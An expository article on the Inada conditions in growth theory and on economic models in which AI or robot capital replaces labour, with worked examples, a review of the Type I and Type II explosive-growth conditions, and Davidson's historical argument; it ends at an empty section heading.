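# The Inada conditions and explosive growth in economic models of AI

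## The Inada conditions and why they stop growth from capital alone

The Inada conditions are assumptions about how much an extra unit of capital (machines, buildings, software) or labour adds to output when that input is very scarce and when it is very abundant. They are named after the Japanese economist Ken-Ichi Inada, who set them out in 1963, and are standard in neoclassical growth theory, where most textbooks start. Under one of these conditions, the extra output from one more unit of capital shrinks towards zero as capital grows and the workforce stays fixed, so an economy cannot keep growing through investment alone.

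The conclusion that capital alone cannot sustain growth depends on labour remaining necessary. If AI systems could do the work that people do, and firms could build more of them as they build machines, labour would no longer be the scarce input that limits growth from capital. Several economic models of advanced AI avoid the limit in this way, and in some of them growth keeps accelerating, which economists call explosive growth.

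### Production functions and the four conditions

A production function, F(K, L), gives the output an economy produces from a quantity K of capital and a quantity L of labour. Growth theorists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), noted that this assumption rules out any scarce resource, such as land, whose supply cannot increase. With constant returns, dividing by L turns the production function into y = f(k), where y is output per worker and k is capital per worker.

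The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of capital with labour held fixed. In per-worker terms it is f′(k), the slope of f. Diminishing returns mean that this slope is positive but falls as k rises: a worker's second computer helps less than the first. Diminishing returns alone do not settle where the slope ends up, though. It could fall from 10 to 9 to 8.5 and level off at 8. The Inada conditions pin down the end points. Irmen and Maussner (2017), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*, state all four as limits, writing F_K and F_L for the marginal products of capital and labour:

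- F_K → ∞ as K → 0. This rules out an economy in which the first machines are only modestly useful, so that a very poor country might never find it possible to build up capital.
- F_K → 0 as K → ∞. This is the upper Inada condition. It rules out machines that go on adding some fixed minimum to output however many of them each worker already has.
- F_L → ∞ as L → 0. This rules out production in which the last few workers are worth only a finite amount.
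- F_L → 0 as L → ∞. This rules out workers who stay usefully productive when there is almost no equipment to go round.

Irmen and Maussner show that, with constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to each input, the four limits hold exactly when both inputs are essential (no output without capital, none without labour) and output can grow without bound if either input does. They derive the upper condition, that the marginal product of capital goes to zero as capital accumulates, from labour being essential. If labour is essential, taking it away from a fixed stock of machines drives output to zero, and so drives output per machine to zero. With constant returns, output per machine depends only on the ratio of capital to labour, so adding machines to a fixed workforce has the same effect. The average product of capital therefore goes to zero as capital accumulates, and so does the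 marginal product, which is below the average.

The same logic applies to economies with more inputs. Irmen and Maussner show that if any one input is essential, the marginal product of every other input falls to zero as that other input alone grows without limit. An economy that no longer needed labour could therefore still meet the upper condition if another input were essential.

### From Uzawa's two-sector model to Inada's comment

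The conditions grew out of a technical problem in the early 1960s. Hirofumi Uzawa, then at Stanford, had modeled a growing economy with two sectors, one making consumer goods and the other capital goods, and wanted to know whether it would settle into balanced growth. HET Website's *The Uzawa Two-Sector* dates his two main papers to 1961 and 1963 and describes the burst of research that followed, most of it in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

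The purpose of the limits is easiest to see in a companion study, Uzawa's *Optimal Growth in a Two-Sector Model of Capital Accumulation* (1963), on how fast a poor country should save. Uzawa assumes that in each sector, as capital per worker rises from zero to infinity, output per worker does too, and the marginal product of capital falls from infinity to zero. Firms in each sector choose the capital per worker at which the ratio of the marginal products of labour and capital equals the ratio of wages to the rental price of capital. Because of the limits, every ratio of wages to rentals corresponds to exactly one choice of capital per worker. Without them, a sector might have no sensible choice at some prices, and the equations would break down.

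Inada commented on this work in *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth: Comments and a Generalization*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1963. According to de la Fonteijne (2015), *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, Inada noticed the conditions Uzawa was relying on and made them more explicit. He offered no economic argument for them; Irmen and Maussner report that he called them "derivative conditions". Others were uneasy about the two-sector theory in general. De la Fonteijne quotes Solow, who was puzzled that stability should depend on which sector used more capital per worker, and Frank Hahn, who said in 1965 that the assumptions needed for a unique equilibrium at each moment were "all terrible assumptions".

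Economists kept using the conditions because they are convenient. Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti (2007), in *Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions*, explain that the conditions guarantee that a planner maximising welfare over time will always consume some output and save some, so theorists don't have to handle corner cases. But the conditions are open to dispute even as theory, since Färe and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, proved that they contradict the formal law of diminishing returns that Ronald Shephard had derived from his axioms of production. The upper condition therefore came into growth theory as a mathematical aid, and nobody inferred it from data on very capital-rich economies, since no such economies existed.

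### The ceiling in Solow's model

Solow's model is the simplest place to watch the upper condition at work. Households save a constant fraction s of output and invest it. The workforce grows at rate n, and capital wears out at rate δ. (Solow measured output net of depreciation and so had no δ; later textbook versions show it separately.) Capital per worker then changes according to

dk/dt = s·f(k) − (n + δ)k.

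The first term is new investment per worker. The second is the investment that it takes merely to stand still, by replacing worn-out machines and equipping new workers. Dividing by k gives the growth rate of capital per worker:

growth rate of k = s·f(k)/k − (n + δ).

The growth rate of capital per worker depends on f(k)/k, the average product of capital. Under the upper condition, additional units of capital eventually add almost no output. As these units come to make up most of the capital stock, the average product also falls towards zero. At some level of k, s·f(k)/k therefore equals n + δ, and capital per worker stops growing. This level is the steady state. If k is above it, investment is too low to replace worn-out capital and equip new workers, so k falls; if k is below it, k rises. The condition at zero capital guarantees that the steady state is above zero, because it makes the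 average product very large when capital is very scarce.

The upper condition is stronger than is needed to stop growth from capital at a given saving rate. That growth stops once the average product of capital falls below (n + δ)/s, which is above zero. The upper condition ensures that it stops at any saving rate, however high.

Numbers help here. The Cobb–Douglas function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), satisfies all four Inada conditions when α lies between 0 and 1. A stands for the level of technology, and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Take A = 1, α = 1/3, s = 0.24, n = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Setting growth to zero gives

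k* = (s/(n + δ))^(1/(1−α)) = 4^1.5 = 8,

so output per worker is 8^(1/3) = 2. An economy that starts with k = 1 sees its capital per worker grow at 18% a year. By k = 4 the rate is down to about 3.5%, and at k = 8 it is zero.

If the saving rate now doubles to 0.48, capital per worker starts growing at 6% a year and output per worker at 2%. This would look like a successful growth policy for a decade or two, but growth fades as the ratio of capital to output approaches its new level, covering half the distance in about 17 years. Capital per worker ends near 22.6 and output per worker near 2.83. Doubling the saving rate therefore raises output per worker by 41% but produces no long-run growth. Consumption per worker ends slightly lower than before, at 1.47 against 1.52, because so much of the extra output goes on maintaining the extra capital.

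Lasting growth in output per worker must therefore come from A. If technology improves at a constant rate g, each improvement raises the marginal product of capital, and investment that had stopped being worthwhile becomes worthwhile again. Output per worker then grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, or 1.5% a year when g is 1% and α is 1/3. (Solow's paper gives a lower rate, αg/(1−α), which leaves out the direct effect of A. This cannot be right, because with a constant saving rate, capital and output must eventually grow at the same rate.) The model does not explain where the improvements come from.

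*Factor-Eliminating Technical Change* (Peretto and Seater, 2007) points out that the upper condition is equivalent to labour being essential, so any theory of perpetual growth is essentially a theory of how people overcome the scarcity of an essential input they cannot produce. The usual answer is that technology makes each worker more productive. The alternative is that people learn to produce without the scarce input. In the limiting case, the AK model, output is proportional to capital.

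The upper condition does not determine how high the ceiling is. If α rises from 1/3 to 0.9 and every other number in the example stays the same, output depends mostly on capital, but the function is still Cobb–Douglas, the upper condition still holds and growth still stops. Output per worker now levels off at 4^9, about 262,000, instead of 2, and the capital–output ratio takes about 115 years to close half of any gap from its steady-state value. Over the next few decades, that economy is hard to distinguish from one with no ceiling.

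### How easily capital replaces labour

The other number that matters is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the rental price of capital, firms that are minimising their costs raise capital per worker by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs gross substitutes; below 1, gross complements. For Cobb–Douglas, σ is exactly 1. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function allows any other fixed value:

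Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Here a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on capital. Irmen and Maussner work out the limits for this family, and Cobb–Douglas is the only member that meets all the Inada conditions.

| | σ below 1 | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product of capital as k → 0 | finite: a^(σ/(σ−1)) | infinite | infinite |
| Marginal product of capital as k → ∞ | zero | zero | above zero: a^(σ/(σ−1)) |
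| Output per worker as k → ∞ | finite: (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1)) | infinite | infinite |
| Labour essential? | yes | yes | no |

When σ is above 1, the upper condition fails. For example, if σ = 2 and a = 1/3, the marginal product of capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below 1/9, because machines can produce something without workers. Saving, depreciation and population growth determine whether that is enough to sustain growth. Solow's paper includes a case with σ = 2 in which capital per worker can rise forever.

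With σ below 1, the upper condition holds and the condition at zero capital fails. If σ = 0.5 and a = 1/3, the marginal product of capital rises only to 3 as capital per worker falls to zero. With n + δ at 0.06, capital per worker would shrink towards zero in an economy that saved less than 2% of its output. Labour also limits output per worker to 1.5, however large the capital stock. This is a tighter restriction than the upper condition imposes, since a Cobb–Douglas economy satisfies that condition and can still reach any level of output per worker with enough capital, even if that level is not worth sustaining.

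Every CES function except Cobb–Douglas breaks one of the Inada conditions, but functions whose σ varies can satisfy them all. Barelli and Pessôa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, bounded an arbitrary production function between two CES functions and concluded that it must approach the Cobb–Douglas form at the extremes. Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, repaired a step in the proof and upheld the main result, but objected that a function whose σ tends to 1 need not approach Cobb–Douglas. They are right: a function that behaves like √k·ln k when k is large has σ tending to 1, but it does not approach a constant multiple of any power of k. Even the weaker claim that σ tends to 1 holds only if σ has a limit. That limit must be 1, because a higher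 one would keep the marginal product of capital above zero and a lower one would cap output. But σ may have no limit: the function k^0.4·exp(−0.05·cos(ln k)) satisfies every Inada condition while its σ keeps swinging between about 0.83 and 1.26. Alcalá (2014), in *On the relation between regular variation and the asymptotic elasticity of substitution*, identified a class of functions for which the full Cobb–Douglas conclusion holds.

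The Inada conditions do not restrict σ at the capital levels that economies actually have. In *Some properties of a production function*, Chilarescu (2026) analyses a function that meets all the Inada conditions. With one set of his illustrative parameters, its σ rises to about 2 when capital per worker is near 16, then falls back towards 1. An economist measuring σ in an economy with this production function could find capital replacing labour as easily as in Solow's example of unlimited growth, even though the upper Inada condition holds.

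## Two ways capital can sustain growth: easy substitution and labour that can be built

Solow published his example of unlimited growth in 1956, seven years before Inada's comment. Solow took the function Y = (a√K + √L)², which is the CES function with σ = 2 and a different choice of units for labour. Output per worker is then

y = (a√k + 1)² = a²k + 2a√k + 1.

The 1 is what a worker produces without equipment, a²k is what the machines produce without workers, and the middle term is the gain from using workers and machines together. As capital accumulates, a²k makes up nearly all of output, and the marginal product of capital falls towards a² but never below it.

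With no depreciation, investment only has to equip new workers to keep capital per worker constant. If s·a² is greater than n, investment always exceeds that amount, so there is no steady state and output per worker rises without limit. If s·a² is smaller than n, output per worker settles at 1/(1 − a√(s/n))². For example, if a is 0.5 and the workforce grows at 2% a year, output per worker levels off at about 11.7 in an economy that saves 4% of its output and at about 55.7 in one that saves 6%, but rises without limit in one that saves more than 8%.

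### Diminishing returns with a floor

In Solow's example, returns to capital always diminish, but the upper Inada condition still fails. Jones and Manuelli (1990) built a theory of growth on this distinction in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*. Their simplest production function is f(k) = bk + g(k), where g is an ordinary function whose slope falls to zero. The marginal product of capital therefore keeps falling, but towards b rather than zero.

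Households in the model choose how much to save, so growth continues only if the floor on the return to capital is high enough to keep them saving. They postpone consumption as long as the return, after depreciation, more than makes up for their impatience. In the standard model, the return eventually falls too low for this, and capital stops accumulating. With a floor, it may never fall that far. If households value consumption next year at 96% of consumption today, and capital wears out at 5% a year, growth continues forever when the floor b is above about 9.2%. With b at 15% and logarithmic utility, consumption growth slows towards a long-run rate of 5.6% a year. A tax on capital income would lower that rate, whereas in an economy with a ceiling it would lower only the level at which growth stops.

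*On Endogenizing Long-Run Growth* (Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare, 1993) lists three ways to get lasting growth out of the neoclassical model, the simplest of which is to drop the upper Inada condition. The limiting case is the AK model, Y = AK, in which g disappears and capital has to mean everything that investment can produce, including skills. Output per worker then grows at a constant rate of sA − (n + δ) from the start. The AK model is less extreme than its lack of workers makes it look, because a production function in which the marginal product of capital falls towards a floor of A has the same long-run growth rate at a given saving rate. In that function, g shrinks to nothing as a share of output.

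Whether the marginal product of capital has a floor depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Palivos and Karagiannis (2010), in *The Elasticity of Substitution as an Engine of Growth*, show that a σ that stays above 1 in the limit as capital accumulates is sufficient for a floor but not necessary. For example, if output behaves like bk + k/ln k at high levels of capital, the marginal product never falls below b, even though σ tends to 1.

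### How high the floor has to be

For the CES function with σ above 1, so that ρ lies between 0 and 1, the marginal product of capital is

F_K = a·[a + (1−a)(L/K)^ρ]^((1/ρ)−1).

As K grows with L fixed, (L/K)^ρ goes to zero and the expression goes to a·a^((1/ρ)−1), which is a^(1/ρ). The average product falls to the same floor, so by Solow's growth equation growth lasts only if

s·a^(1/ρ) > n + δ.

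For example, two economies might both have ρ = 1/2 (σ = 2), a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5% and a constant population. In the first, a is 1/3, so the floor is 0.11. Investment at the floor is 2.8% of the capital stock, which does not cover depreciation, so growth stops when output per worker reaches about 6.9. In the second, a is 0.6, so the floor is 0.36. Investment at the floor is 9% of the capital stock, and growth settles at 4% a year. Both economies break the upper Inada condition, but only the second keeps growing. Breaking the condition is necessary for capital alone to sustain growth at a constant saving rate, but not sufficient.

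The economy with a = 1/3 would pass the test if it saved more than 45% of its output, or if σ rose above about 3.2 with everything else unchanged. In the economy with a = 0.6, the saving rate affects growth permanently, unlike in the Cobb–Douglas example. Doubling the saving rate to 50% would raise long-run growth from 4% to 13% a year.

Models of AI that leave out depreciation can hide this test, because any positive floor passes when n and δ are both zero. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey such models and ask whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. A longer, earlier version of the survey mostly ignores depreciation, though they warn in a note that including it can tighten the requirement on ρ. They also point out there that when technology is already raising workers' productivity at a steady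 rate, raising σ above 1 speeds up growth only if capital alone could grow faster than that rate. For example, capital that could grow by 1% a year on its own adds nothing to the long-run growth rate of an economy whose technology already delivers 2%.

Moreover, the floor is needed only in the sector that makes capital goods. Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare give an example, due to the economist Sergio Rebelo, in which machines make machines without workers, while consumer goods still need labour in a Cobb–Douglas function. If the capital stock grows at 6% a year and capital's exponent in consumer goods is 1/3, consumption grows at 2% a year for ever. But Trammell and Korinek note that if σ in the consumer sector were below 1, labour would hold consumption back no matter how many machines there were.

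### Labour that firms can build

The other way to sustain growth leaves the production function as it was. Capital and labour can go on being as hard to substitute as in Cobb–Douglas, with both essential, if firms can build something that does the work of labour. The idea goes back to 2001, when Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, let sufficiently cheap computers join the workforce. Trammell and Korinek reduce it to one equation:

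Y = A(zK)^α·(L + θ(1−z)K)^(1−α).

K is the total capital stock. A fraction z of it is equipment, the machines that people work with, and the rest is robots, which could equally be software. One unit of robot capital does the work of θ people, so building a robot that replaces one person takes 1/θ units of output. The second bracket is the total supply of labour services, human and robotic.

At first there are no robots, and z is 1. Another unit of equipment would add αY/K to output. The same unit built as robots would add θ workers, each worth (1−α)Y/L. Robots therefore become worth building once

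K/L > α/(θ(1−α)).

Below this ratio equipment is scarce, people are cheap, and the economy behaves exactly as in Solow's model. Above it, firms divide capital so that the last unit earns the same in either use. This gives

zK = α(K + L/θ) and labour services = (1−α)(θK + L).

Putting these two quantities back into the production function gives

Y = A·α^α·(1−α)^(1−α)·θ^(1−α)·(K + L/θ),

which is linear in K. Equipment still has diminishing returns if labour services stay fixed, and labour services have them if equipment stays fixed. But neither stays fixed. Of every extra unit of capital, a fraction α becomes equipment and 1−α becomes robots, so the ratio of equipment to labour services never changes. With constant returns to scale, the marginal product of capital therefore stays where it is.

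The Cobb–Douglas function of equipment and labour services still satisfies every Inada condition. The upper condition fails only when output is written as a function of total capital and human workers, because humans are no longer essential. In that form, the robot economy has perfect substitution (σ is infinite), even though σ between equipment and labour services is still 1. Trammell and Korinek, Hanson and later users of the model discuss it in terms of substitution and do not mention Inada, but they remove the assumption behind the upper condition.

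The saving test applies here too. The table takes the Cobb–Douglas economy that stopped growing at an output per worker of 2 (A = 1, α = 1/3, s = 0.24, n = 0.01, δ = 0.05), holds technology fixed, and adds robots at four different costs.

| People replaced by one unit of capital (θ) | Capital per worker at which robots pay | Output per worker in the long run | Wage in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
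| 0.05 | 10 (never reached) | stops at 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 5 | stops at 2.10 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | grows at 2% a year | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.05 | grows at 53% a year | 0.25 |

When θ is 0.05, growth stops before robots are worth building. When θ is 0.1, firms build them, but each unit of capital then produces too little to cover its own replacement and equip new workers, and output ends only 5% higher. Lasting growth requires θ above about 0.325. Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make robots worthwhile at any fixed cost. Their argument depends on technology continuing to improve. In the first row, wages stop rising before robots become worthwhile.

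*Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population* (Sasaki, 2022) applies the same test to Japan. With α at 0.3, depreciation of 7% and a population shrinking by 0.19% a year, growth from capital alone requires a saving rate above 12.5%. Japanese households save about 10%, so growth in output per head would stop. A saving rate of 15% would sustain it at 1.3% a year. I would not put much weight on this conclusion about Japan.

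The household rate leaves out what companies reinvest. The model also assumes that one unit of capital replaces exactly one person, but nobody has measured this ratio.

For growth to last, robots must also be able to build robots. The earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey describes a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can do any job in making final goods, but robot-making has its own production function. If robot-making depends on people, the shortage of people limits the number of robots, and output reaches a higher limit instead of growing indefinitely. Growth continues only if adding one unit of robot labour to robot-making yields more than one unit of new robot labour when capital is plentiful.

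Automating existing tasks one at a time can produce the same result. *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model* (Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, 2023) divides production into many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. If the share of tasks done by machines is fixed, output is Cobb–Douglas and that share is capital's exponent, so the upper condition holds. If firms can automate any task whenever doing so is profitable, they automate more as capital accumulates, and the exponent rises towards 1 just fast enough to make output linear in capital. This result requires that every task can be automated. If machines could do at most 90% of tasks, the exponent would stop at 0.9 and the upper condition would hold again.

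Hanson's version is more cautious than the one-equation model. He assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling people, machines and everything else less than doubles output. Under that assumption, building more machines cannot sustain growth alone. Growth in his model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year when machines take over human work, but the faster growth comes from improving technology, chiefly the halving of computer prices every two years. Without that progress, long-run growth would be zero.

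### Labour's share and wages

Labour's share of income falls towards zero whenever capital sustains growth, except in special cases such as Rebelo's. Wages can still rise. In the CES economy with a = 0.6, labour's share falls from 40% to about 6% as capital per worker rises from 1 to 100, but the wage rises more than sixfold, from 0.4 to 2.56, because people and machines still complement each other a little. In the long run, wages in this economy grow at 2% a year, half as fast as output.

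In the robot economy, wages stop rising as soon as firms start to build robots, because more capital then brings workers more competitors as well as more equipment. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration by people with the same mix of skills as the natives, where wages return to their earlier level once the capital stock has caught up. With θ at 0.5, the wage stays at 0.67 permanently, half of what workers earn in the economy that never builds robots and stops growing. Cheaper robots lower the wage further, as the table shows, unless general technology improves fast enough to compensate. Workers who own capital could still become richer, because total income keeps rising.

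With fixed technology, growth in all these economies settles at a constant rate. In the robot economy with θ at 0.5, growth in output per worker slows from 6% a year when capital per worker is 1 to 3.2% when it is 8, and then falls towards 2%. The 53% a year in the table's last row would multiply output per worker about 200-fold in a decade, but it is not explosive growth because it is a steady exponential rate.

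## What turns steady growth into explosive growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two forms of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, instead defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. The robot economy's steady growth of 53% a year passes this threshold but is neither type of explosion, while growth in a Type I explosion can stay below 30% a year for decades.

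### A linear economy with improving technology

The simplest Type I explosion happens in an AK economy whose technology keeps improving. Capital in such an economy grows at the rate sA − δ, and output grows at that rate plus g, the growth rate of A:

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ.

In Solow's model, steady improvement in technology gives steady growth. Here the level of technology, A, also determines how fast capital can be used to produce more capital, so every improvement permanently raises the growth rate.

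With a saving rate of s = 0.25, depreciation of δ = 0.05, and capital productivity A that starts at 0.33 and grows at g = 0.02 a year, output at first grows at 5.25% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and output growth has reached 13.5%. Growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth after about 70 years, when A has quadrupled. Output is then about 30,000 times its starting level, so the economy would be unrecognisable long before it met his definition.

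### How output can become infinite at a finite date

In that example technology improves at 2% a year whatever happens in the economy. Suppose instead that better technology speeds up its own improvement:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+φ),

where c is a constant and φ measures how far existing ideas help find new ones. The growth rate of A is c·A^φ. If φ is zero, the rate is constant, and if φ is negative, it falls as A rises. If φ is positive, a higher A means faster growth, which raises A sooner. Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating gives

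A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φ·c·t)^(−1/φ),

where A₀ is the starting level. The bracket shrinks steadily, and when it reaches zero, A is infinite. This happens at

t* = 1/(φ·c·A₀^φ) = 1/(φ × initial growth rate).

With initial growth of 2% and φ = 0.5, the date is 100 years away. Most of the acceleration comes late. Growth is 4% after 50 years, reaches 20% after 90 and passes 30% in the 94th year.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same equation to an AI system that improves its own intelligence, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. For output to explode as well, the extra intelligence would have to bring rapid progress in physical tasks.

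Some critics reject the models because output cannot become infinite. Davidson replies that every model applies only within some range, and this one would stop applying before output became infinite. That is a fair defence of the equation, but it also means nobody should read t* as a forecast.

### Research that runs on capital

Real research takes people, laboratories and computers. Aghion and colleagues therefore give capital a role in research as well as in goods production, and hold the population and the number of human researchers constant. Leaving out constants, their model is

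Y = A·K^α and dA/dt = K^ξ·A^φ,

where ξ is capital's exponent in research and φ is below 1. They interpret α and ξ as the shares of tasks that machines perform in goods production and in research.

Capital and technology now raise each other. If technology improves by 1%, capital eventually rises by about 1/(1−α) per cent, or 1.5% when α is 1/3. More capital means more research, so a lasting 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/(1−φ) per cent. Multiplying the two effects shows whether the original 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more or less than 1%.

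Trammell and Korinek reach the condition with a short piece of algebra. If capital stays proportional to output, then K is proportional to A·K^α, and so to A^(1/(1−α)). The growth rate of technology, K^ξ·A^(φ−1), is then proportional to

A^(ξ/(1−α) − (1−φ)).

This has the same form as the self-improvement equation, so there is a Type II explosion if the exponent is positive, which means that

ξ/((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1.

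Trammell and Korinek write β for 1−φ and state the condition as ξ/(1−α) > β. Aghion and colleagues also give technology its own exponent in goods production, which multiplies the left-hand side. When that exponent is 1, the two conditions are identical. Neither condition includes the saving rate or depreciation, whereas the test for sustained growth from capital alone includes both.

Goods production in this model is Cobb–Douglas, so it satisfies every Inada condition, and if A were constant, growth would stop as in Solow's model. But the upper Inada condition concerns capital growing while everything else stays fixed, and here technology grows too. An explosion depends on whether there are increasing returns to all accumulable factors together. Suppose people still do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and φ is 1/2. The left-hand side is then 2, and output becomes infinite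 at a finite date, even though labour is essential and the upper condition holds.

The algebra assumes that capital stays proportional to output, but capital lags behind output when growth accelerates. A proof therefore has to show that the lag cannot prevent the explosion. The proof published by Aghion and colleagues had an error in its last step, which Philip Trammell found and corrected with a new proof. Charles Jones suspected that a cleaner proof existed and used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one, which Jones (2026) posted in full in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

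The AI-written proof replaces K with u = K^(1−α) and A with v = A^(1−φ). Leaving out constants and depreciation, the model becomes

du/dt = v^(1/(1−φ)) and dv/dt = u^(ξ/(1−α)).

Each variable's rate of change now depends only on the other variable, and the product of the two exponents is the left-hand side of the loop condition. Combining the equations shows that dv/dt eventually exceeds a constant times v^η, where η exceeds 1 exactly when that product exceeds 1. When it does, v becomes infinite at a finite date, by the same reasoning that gave t*. Depreciation removes only a fixed fraction of u each year, so it can delay the explosion but not prevent it.

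The delay could be very long. With α = 1/3 and ξ = φ = 1/2, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.5, well above 1. But if technology initially improves by 1% a year, the explosion is 400 years away by Trammell and Korinek's algebra, and the lag in capital delays it further.

### How quickly research gets harder

Research effort has grown greatly over the past century, but technology in the richest countries has not improved any faster. A common explanation is that ideas are becoming harder to find. In the model, this means φ is below 1, so a fixed research effort produces slower and slower growth.

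Economists measure the returns to research by comparing how fast technology has grown with how fast research effort has grown. If machines did all the research, these returns would equal ξ/(1−φ), and dividing them by 1−α would give the strength of the loop. With α at 1/3, returns must exceed 2/3 for growth to become explosive. Trammell and Korinek report the estimates below.

| | Returns to research | Strength of the loop at α = 1/3 |
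|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Whole economy, with researchers' ability held constant | about 3/5 | 0.9 |
| AI software | above 1 | above 1.5 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | 7.5 |

The economy-wide figure of 1/3, which comes from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, implies no explosion. At that figure, automated research would not even sustain steady growth without population growth. The higher figure of 3/5 corrects for a fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. Developers could avoid that fall by running many copies of their best AI model. The higher figure gives a loop strength of 0.9, which is still too low, but raising α from 1/3 to 0.4 would bring it to exactly 1.

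The figure of 5 for semiconductors comes from chip efficiency growing five times as fast as the research workforce. This estimate assumes that chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries, so it is too high if those advances helped. A loop strength of 7.5 would apply to the whole economy only if better chips were the only progress the economy needed.

Even a feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth could bring a burst of rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

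Past returns to research may also be a poor guide to the returns when machines do it. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas might be getting harder to find. First, people must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. AI could overcome this by absorbing far more knowledge than any person. Second, researchers may have already found the easiest ideas. In that case, they argue, AI might help researchers search, but it would not change which ideas are left to find.

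Another dispute is whether the estimates show that progress is getting harder across the economy. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that entrepreneurs might drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one. Research on each existing product would then keep getting harder, even if progress across the economy did not.

Economists who doubt that ideas are getting harder to find need another explanation for why more researchers have not brought faster growth. One possibility is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so adding researchers eventually makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for AI systems that improve AI. Another is that an invention earns profits only until a better one replaces it, so firms would cut back on research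 if inventions came too quickly. Trammell and Korinek show that either could cap the growth rate of technology even after machines take over research. They add that the data behind the 1/3 estimate cannot be used to tell whether research gets harder quickly or adding researchers helps little.

These disputes matter much less if machines can also replace people in goods production. As α approaches 1, the strength of the loop goes to infinity, however low the returns to research. When output is linear in capital, better technology permanently raises the growth rate of capital. Faster-growing capital speeds up research, which raises the growth rate of capital again. Trammell and Korinek therefore find a Type II explosion for any positive ξ and any φ below 1. Even if something caps technology's growth rate at a positive level, a Type I explosion still occurs, as in the 70-year example.

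Growth can explode only once capital is productive enough to replace itself. In a pure AK economy where sA is below δ, the capital stock shrinks, and research could fade away before technology improves enough to reverse the decline. The robot economy avoids this because people keep producing, so research continues until robots are worth building and can sustain growth.

### Davidson's argument from history

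Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. He argues that the loop has operated before, with people instead of machines.

Davidson starts from the long-run record, in which annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He attributes much of this acceleration to population being accumulable, meaning that more output fed more people. Those people had more ideas, which raised output again. Because everyone can use an idea at once, doubling both population and ideas more than doubles output. As evidence, he cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by population in 10,000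 BCE exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500.

Five regions are a small sample, though, and the ancient data are very uncertain. The main objection is that growth may have sped up only once, around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons specific to that period. Davidson acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth favours this view. He also reports that David Roodman's model, which relies on the population loop, underpredicts growth around the Industrial Revolution. He still thinks the loop probably played an important part.

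The next premise is that the demographic transition ended the loop. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth in income per head in the leading economies has since stayed close to 2% a year. Another explanation for the end of acceleration is that the difficulty of research rose faster in the twentieth century. Davidson replies that in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the observed difficulty of research if population had still risen with output. In the same models, the demographic transition would have stopped the acceleration even if research had been easier. His reply depends on those models, and he remains uncertain about the cause.

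Davidson's last premise is that AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do any work that people do, at lower cost, then investing output would again increase the supply of labour. More ideas would mean more output, more AI systems and more ideas. The main objection is that some essential tasks may be hard to automate. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* adds that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed life in the United States while growth stayed near 2% a year. Davidson answers that earlier technologies automated only part of production and research. In the models, full automation has much more radical effects, because firms can then produce labour as well as equipment.

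Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He puts the probability that AI able to replace all human workers would cause it at more than one in three. He also finds stagnation plausible, since slower population growth would slow growth in the number of researchers. The economists in a survey he cites were more sceptical of rapid growth. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, but the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI.

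### Linked research sectors

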